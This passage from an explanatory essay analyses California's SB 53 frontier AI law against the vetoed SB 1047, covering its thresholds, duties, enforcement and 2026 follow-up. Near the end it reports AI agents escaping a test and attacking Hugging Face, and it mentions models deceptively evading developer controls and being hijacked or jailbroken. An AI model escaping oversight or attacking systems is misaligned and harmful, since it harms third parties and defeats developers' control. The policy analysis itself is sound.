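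Staff explained that two tiers let the state require more of "better-resourced" developers while keeping basic transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection for all developers above the compute threshold. Compared with the July amendments, the September bill reduced the duties of companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. It added duties for companies below $100 million, which the July amendments had exempted entirely.

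The amendments also dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. Newsom later signed SB 813, a separate bill on independent safety assessments, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

Staff expected that more efficient training might reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, which was a good reason to revisit the threshold. They wrote that the Department could recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities, though the bill told it to keep its definitions aimed at models and developers "at the frontier." The Department could therefore suggest covering a model that matched the best ones with less training compute, but not a model a year behind them or a protein-design tool.

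The bill also directed the Department to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. These criteria resemble the working group's three practical tests, on which measures of a model's abilities did badly. The instructions therefore favored keeping compute as the measure, even though staff described the review as a chance to move beyond it.

Without the July provision, no official had to report to the Legislature if smaller developers became dangerous. Nobody has reported who asked for its removal. The coalition had objected to the Attorney General's powers over scope in general, so the reporting duty may have been removed along with those powers.

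In its letter on the September text, the coalition again complained of "small but malicious models," the phrase it had used against SB 1047 in 2024. This time it cited the working group's caution about developer size. The September text covered fewer small models than the July text, and the coalition thanked Wiener for the recent amendments.

Anthropic supported the bill and its exemption, arguing that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models. That reasonably describes who leads the field, but the staff analyses listed DeepSeek's R1 among examples of modern frontier models. R1 would not have counted as a frontier model under the bill, because it took only roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

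### Who the enacted law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, has four definitions that build on one another:

- A **foundation model** is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks.
- A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- A **frontier developer** is someone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, using that much computing power.
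- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The first definition leaves out specialized models of any size. If a company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only designed proteins, SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier model. SB 1047 did not exclude specialized models, so it would have covered that model if the computing cost more than $100 million. The difference was theoretical in 2025, since no known biological model had come close to 10^26 operations.

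The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and be covered. Without this rule, developers could stay below the threshold by moving more of the training to later stages.

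As enacted, SB 53 has no minimum training cost, although GovTech described it as applying to models with more than $100 million invested in them. Falling computing prices therefore can't take models out of its scope the way they would have under SB 1047.

The revenue test counts all sales by a developer and its affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are under its control, or share the same owner. A large retailer that trained one frontier model would therefore have the heavier duties even if it earned nothing from AI. A start-up can take billions in investment from a large technology company and stay in the lower tier, so long as the investor doesn't control it. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer whose sales rose from $300 million in one year to $2 billion in the next would not move to the higher tier until the year after that.

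### Duties and penalties

Every frontier developer has to publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report gives the developer's website and contact information, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

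A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." In it, the company explains, among other things, how it decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using the model internally. The company chooses its own standards. Its release reports must summarize its risk assessments and how outside evaluators were involved. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

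| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | any AI model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | foundation models above 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Effect of revenue | none | heavier duties only above $500 million |
| Changes to the threshold | an agency could revise the compute figures yearly | the Department of Technology advises and the Legislature decides |
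| Harm in view | mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Before training | safety protocol, protection against theft, ability to shut down | no separate duties |
| At release | risk assessment, and no release if an unreasonable risk remains | public report, with risk summaries from large developers |
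| Independent audits | yearly from 2026 | none |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |

The largest companies face much smaller penalties under SB 53 than they would have under SB 1047. SB 1047's penalties could have reached about $42 million for the $139 million training run used earlier as an example. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it.

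The penalty clause applies only to a "large frontier developer," even for duties that apply to every frontier developer. If a company with $40 million in revenue fails to report a critical safety incident, it breaks the law, but the Attorney General can't seek a penalty under the clause. The staff analysis doesn't explain this. It may be deliberate, or the wording may be left over from July, when only large developers had duties. The whistleblower rules have separate remedies, so an employee of a small frontier developer can still go to court over retaliation.

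Those rules also cover smaller models than the rest of the law does. They protect employees who handle safety risks and report a danger from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. SB 1047 would have protected an employee who warned the authorities about a narrow protein model, but this chapter of SB 53 doesn't.

Incident reporting works less well for small models. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. But it defines a critical safety incident only in terms of frontier models, so on a strict reading, no incident involving a smaller model qualifies. The working group had recommended a reporting system that did not depend on compute.

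Legislators acknowledged the gap in the bill's findings. In finding (k), they wrote that the state should watch the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." In finding (n), they accepted that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. Finding (n) is close to Newsom's prediction, but it postpones the response and covers only foundation models, not specialist tools.

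### Five cases

The table compares the two bills on five hypothetical models. It includes SB 53 as it stood on 8 July, before the committee added the revenue condition.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53, 8 July | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory's biggest model, 3 × 10^26 operations | full duties | full duties | full duties |
| The same laboratory's distilled model, 5 × 10^24 | none | covered unless the laboratory justified leaving it out | none |
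| A start-up's model, 1.5 × 10^26, company revenue $40 million | full duties | full duties | short report and incident reporting, without penalties |
| A biology model, 10^24 | none | none | none |
| A company's fine-tuned copy of another firm's open-weight model | none for the company | probably none | probably none |

At $2 per chip-hour, the biggest model would cost about $417 million to train, well above SB 1047's cost threshold, and its developer presumably has enough revenue to meet SB 53's test.

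The distilled model falls outside the enacted law because its own training took few operations. The law counts later training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model," but a model trained on another model's answers is not a modified version of that model. A small model made by removing parameters from the large one would probably be covered, because the large model's training run is part of its history. Two small models with the same abilities could therefore have different legal status depending on how the laboratory made them.

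The change between July and September could also matter for well-known models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 was 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, releasing GPT-5 would not have triggered a report under the enacted rules, but it would have under the July text if OpenAI had trained any other foundation model above the threshold.

The start-up's run would cost about $208 million, which investors could supply. Under SB 53, the start-up would publish a few basic facts about the model at release. The revenue test matches danger least well in this case, because the two models could have the same dangerous abilities but only the laboratory would have to describe its tests for them.

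The biology model meets neither condition in the enacted law. Its training took a hundredth of the required operations, and it is probably not a foundation model. It produces only DNA sequences, so it would struggle to meet the requirement for general output, though its training data, genomes from every branch of life, could arguably count as a broad data set. Even if the Legislature lowered the threshold to 10^23, as President Biden's order did for biological models, the definition would still exclude it.

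The last case is the hardest to interpret. Suppose a company downloads a model that another firm trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then fine-tunes it with 1 percent as much compute. The resulting model took more than 10^26 operations in total, but the definition of a frontier developer counts the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use," and this company used only 2 × 10^24. Counting the first firm's run as well would make a frontier developer of any clinic that fine-tuned such a model on its own records, which can't be what legislators who wanted to spare smaller companies intended.

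The original developer's duties are less clear once someone else has changed its model. The law requires a developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models but doesn't specify whether these include copies that others have modified. The coalition asked for a sentence excluding models substantially changed by unaffiliated parties, but the enacted law doesn't contain one. The question doesn't arise for many of the open-weight models available in 2026, because their developers used around 5 × 10^24 operations, too few for either the original or the copy to be a frontier model.

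### Did Newsom contradict himself?

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. He said in the Office of the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), that the law protected communities while letting the industry thrive. He told the Senate in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that it would help the state monitor and respond to critical safety incidents. He also presented it as a way to press the federal government to act on national standards, as quoted in MLex's *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor* (2025). The press release does not mention smaller or specialized models.

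SB 53 is mostly no better than SB 1047 on the points Newsom raised in 2024. It still covers only the largest models, ignores whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, and applies to a large model even if people use it for trivial tasks. Newsom had insisted that any framework keep pace with the technology, but only the Legislature can change the thresholds in the law he signed. Under SB 1047, an agency in his own administration could have changed them, subject to a board's approval.

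Some differences between the bills favor Newsom. SB 53 covers cheap training runs above 10^26 operations, which SB 1047's cost floor would have excluded. It also lets the Department of Technology recommend replacing compute with another measure, whereas the agency in SB 1047 could have changed only the numbers. Newsom could also say that SB 53 followed a report by experts, as he had asked. But SB 53 requires nothing of a developer that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations or that makes only specialist tools, and it dropped the few provisions of SB 1047 that might have helped.

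The best defense of the governor is that a crude threshold is tolerable when it triggers disclosure, but much less so when it triggers liability. Under SB 1047, the developer of a harmless model that was wrongly covered would have paid for audits and risked large penalties, whereas under SB 53 it has to publish documents that the leading companies mostly published already. In its letter of support, Anthropic similarly contrasted disclosure with what it called the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." SB 53 also uses compute as a first filter, roughly as the working group advised.

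The defense can also address the worry about false security. A law that makes companies describe their precautions gives less assurance than one that forbids unsafe releases, so people have less reason to relax. Legislators also wrote the warning about smaller companies into the law, which makes the gap harder to overlook.

This argument answers the complaint that SB 1047 covered too much, but it is a poor answer to the complaint that the bill covered too little. Light duties reduce the burden of covering a harmless model by mistake, but also of covering small models. A university group that releases a protein-design tool could list its intended uses and a contact address in an afternoon. If disclosure requires so little that a crude threshold does little harm, it is hard to see why the lowest tier should start at 10^26 operations.

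Newsom's praise for the law also risked creating the false confidence he had warned about in 2024. In the press release, he described it as safety legislation that "builds public trust" in a fast-changing technology, which is welcome if the law deserves that trust.

Newsom's two decisions are consistent if he was weighing each bill's burdens against its benefits. On that account, he vetoed SB 1047 because its duties were heavy and signed SB 53 because its duties were light, though both bills had much the same gap for smaller models. That is a respectable position, but it means the gap could not have been a sufficient reason for the veto.

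### What the signing adds on motive

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had quoted Newsom's 2024 objection to legislators in July. Two trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, called on him to veto SB 53, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. He could have raised the same objection to SB 53, and the case for it was stronger by then because DeepSeek had shown what a model could do with a small fraction of 10^26 operations.

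His administration also helped shape the bill. In the SB 53 press release, Wiener, who had complained of the governor's office's silence on SB 1047, thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation." Wiener didn't specify which changes the administration wanted, so the September cuts can't be attributed to it. But the excuse that a governor can only accept or reject what the Legislature sends him is much weaker for SB 53.

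The removal of the Attorney General's reporting duty is the strongest sign that the danger from smaller developers was not a priority for Newsom. The duty would have required the Attorney General to tell the Legislature if those developers became dangerous, and it would have placed no burden on any company. A governor who cared even moderately about that danger could have asked to keep it. He may never have noticed the removal among dozens of amendments, but that would also suggest the subject was not a priority.

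The industry's reaction fits the view that the burden on developers mattered most. Meta called the law "a positive step," and OpenAI said it was pleased with the path toward matching federal rules. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs credited the law with some thoughtful provisions for start-ups. KQED made the point in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Two trade associations still wanted a veto, so Newsom was not simply doing what the industry asked, but the largest developers could accept the bill.

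None of this proves that Newsom invented the objection in 2024. He may have seen small models as a real but distant problem, as legislators treated them in finding (n).

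## The California threshold in force and in other laws, 2026

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It does not require them to disclose training compute, even in the report they publish with a new frontier model, so outsiders have to estimate which models exceed the threshold.

### Which models and companies the law covers

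Published accounts differ on whether any current model meets the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that none does, because the threshold is "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs." Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cite outside analysts who thought a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

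Brookings is almost certainly wrong that existing models are all several orders of magnitude below the threshold. A model that far below it would have taken about 10^23 operations, roughly as many as the smaller version of the DNA model Evo 2. Epoch AI's estimates, though speculative, put GPT-5 at about two-thirds of the threshold and Grok 4 at five times the threshold. Brookings also counts five to eight companies under the law, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which would be impossible if nobody had trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. The mistake seems to come from treating the revenue test as a separate way for a company to be covered. The law firm O'Melveny correctly describes companies with more than $500 million in revenue as a subset of the developers already above the compute threshold.

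Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 and what Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote about OpenAI could both be correct if the company had trained another model using more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI would then be a frontier developer, but it still would not have to publish a release report on GPT-5.

The lower tier, for frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, probably includes few companies. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run just above the threshold costs about $139 million, more than a quarter of that revenue limit. Normally, only a company funded mainly by investors would spend that much. xAI is only a few years old but probably falls outside this tier, because the revenue test counts affiliates and Elon Musk also controls SpaceX.

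SB 53 may also influence companies below the threshold. Brookings suggests that start-ups will voluntarily adopt similar safety practices as customers, investors and acquirers come to expect them. This forecast is more plausible for a start-up selling a chatbot to banks than for a university group giving away a protein-design tool. Brookings also reports that some venture capital investors worry about the cost.

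### Accusations and enforcement

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came in February 2026, after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with the release, and that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance."

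Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework and must then follow it, so the dispute was partly about what OpenAI had promised. According to Fortune, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant a statement in the model's safety report to clarify it. Officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The episode showed that a company can interpret its own rules after someone accuses it of breaking them, a weakness unrelated to model size.

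A much more serious case followed in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

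Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, that OpenAI missed earlier signs of agents escaping, and that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

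The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state stop conduct that endangers the public. Some of the alleged conduct, such as misleading the public about safeguards and ignoring the company's own policies, resembles violations of SB 53. Bonta may have chosen the older laws for their remedies. SB 53's penalty clause allows at most $1 million per violation, and he is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct.

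Neither of these older laws has a compute or revenue threshold, so Bonta could bring the same claims against a start-up whose small model attacked another company. This supports Kohler and Klaus's 2024 point about ordinary tort law and leaves a smaller gap below 10^26 than Newsom suggested. But such lawsuits usually come after harm, and SB 53 would not require the start-up to test its model beforehand or report the attack.

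Even a covered developer may have little to report. Apart from incidents involving injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, the main reportable incident listed by Regulatory Oversight (2025) is a model deceptively getting around its developer's controls "outside of testing" in a way that significantly increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so it may not have counted if the exception covers every kind of test. If the exception covers only tests meant to provoke deception, a hacking exercise that spread beyond the test could still qualify. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned in 2025 that SB 53's reporting standard was significantly higher than in earlier drafts, which might leave governments less informed.

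Enforcing these laws takes technical skill, including the ability to check a company's count of operations. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists."

### A number with two jobs

The Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommendations on SB 53's definitions every year. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom as governor later that month. Singer and Phillips-Robins present these yearly reports as the law's response to more efficient training.

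The Department's task is difficult because the number had two jobs in 2024. It stood for a level of capability that nobody had yet tested, and it stood for the leading edge of the industry. The two have since moved apart. Foley estimated the largest training run of that time at 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. By 2026, the number would have to be:

- about 1.6 × 10^27 to remain twice the size of the largest run, if the leaders' compute grew fourfold a year;
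- about 1.1 × 10^25 to remain at the capability of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, if the compute needed fell threefold a year.

These figures differ by a factor of more than 140 after two years. At 10^26, the law covers developers that have fallen well behind the leaders and misses some that have caught up with the leaders of 2024. Newsom's objection supports the lower figure. SB 53 directs the Department to keep its definitions aimed at the frontier, which supports the higher figure or no change. A capability test would remove the need to choose between them, but Newsom's working group found that researchers had not agreed on which tests to trust.

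The revenue test makes it less urgent to raise the threshold to protect start-ups, because companies with modest sales will have only the lighter duties however cheap 10^26 operations become. But it does nothing about dangerous models below the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of DeepSeek, whose models fall below 10^26. Tests by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation found these models far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A hijacked model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in its input, and a jailbroken one ignores its safeguards. On this evidence, a smaller model can be riskier to use even when it is no more capable. However, DeepSeek is Chinese, so a lower threshold in California might have changed little.

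John Bailey offers a different defense of laws like SB 53 in the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules can't keep up with AI. That is a good argument for letting companies choose their own safety methods, but a weaker one for the threshold, which is itself a fixed rule.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence. It argues that the state should first make companies disclose what they know, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. It includes the decision about which companies to cover among the choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. But almost all the evidence will come from developers above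 the threshold, so the state could collect it for ten years and still learn very little about whether smaller models are dangerous.

Brookings mentions another criticism, that companies may stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid the $500 million revenue test. Companies seem unlikely to stay below the compute threshold often, because they would have to accept a weaker model to escape duties that mostly consist of publishing documents. Avoiding the revenue test is difficult because affiliates' revenue counts.

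### What other lawmakers chose

| Law | What it applies to | Smaller general models | Specialist tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | foundation models above 10^26 operations | no | no |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, or others that regulators designate | only if designated | probably not |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | the most powerful models | not the target | not the target |
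| California SB 947 | employers that rely on automated decisions | yes | yes, if an employer uses them this way |
| California SB 1119 | companion chatbots that minors use | yes | no |

The lower European threshold would still miss most of the open-weight models that raised doubts about SB 1047. Epoch AI's estimates for o1 and GPT-5 fall between the European threshold of 10^25 and the Californian threshold of 10^26, so only the European one covers them. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 are below both. Lowering California's threshold to the European level would therefore mainly have added models from large American developers. European regulators can also designate a model below 10^25, and for smaller general models that power matters more than the threshold.

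New York and Illinois followed California with similar frameworks, inspired by SB 53 according to Ziosi and her co-authors. AEI describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws are aimed at the most powerful models, so they are not meant to cover a biology tool like Evo 2. New York's legislators originally wanted more severe penalties. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings. In Michigan, a Republican bill that would have added outside audits to similar transparency rules was in committee in October 2025.

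Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 creates a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. An auditor could examine a small model as well as a large one, but someone has to request the audit, and SB 53 gives the maker of a protein-design tool no reason to do so.

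The laws that most clearly reach small systems regulate how people use them. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, objecting to "overly broad definitions." SB 1119 protects minors who use companion chatbots and requires operators to undergo independent child safety audits. Newsom had vetoed a bill on such chatbots a year earlier. Both laws fit the complaint in his 2024 veto message that SB 1047 ignored where a system is used. Neither concerns mass-casualty attacks, so they address his objection about smaller models only if he meant ordinary models in sensitive settings.

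### The November recommendations

In September 2026, after AI hacking incidents that year, Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. The Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have put in charge of updating the compute thresholds, published the results in November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The UA.News article *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not binding and would need legislation.

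The agency proposed mandatory safety standards and ongoing testing by licensed outside organizations. CalMatters reports that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. The bill Newsom vetoed allowed 72 hours. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Officials would then use compute to gauge an activity that worries them, as well as the size of a finished model.

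Accounts differ on who would have to follow the new standards. The governor's press release, published in Random Lengths News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to standards "that all AI companies must follow." UA.News limits them to major developers of advanced models, and CalMatters writes that developers of "large AI systems" would have to show that they can shut their models down. The narrower version is more likely, since press releases often simplify. If the broader version is right, Newsom has proposed safety duties for the small developers that SB 1047 left out.

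The proposed shutdown power comes closer to the test of "actual risks" that Newsom asked for in 2024. UA.News reports that officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. A company could shut down a model on its own servers, but not downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

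The governor's office collected favorable reactions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the report "sharp and tightly focused on the most important things," according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

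### Federal pressure on state laws

According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53, but both stressed the need for federal preemption, a national law that displaces state ones. Brookings also describes an executive order meant to penalize states that regulate AI, and considers its effect uncertain. Mondaq reports that in late September 2026, while Newsom was deciding on that year's bills, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation. When he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, Newsom called for "robust, national regulations."

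Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if the two are similar. A federal law that displaced state AI rules could, depending on its wording, remove SB 947 and SB 1119 along with SB 53. For people affected by smaller systems, losing SB 947 and SB 1119 would matter more than losing SB 53.
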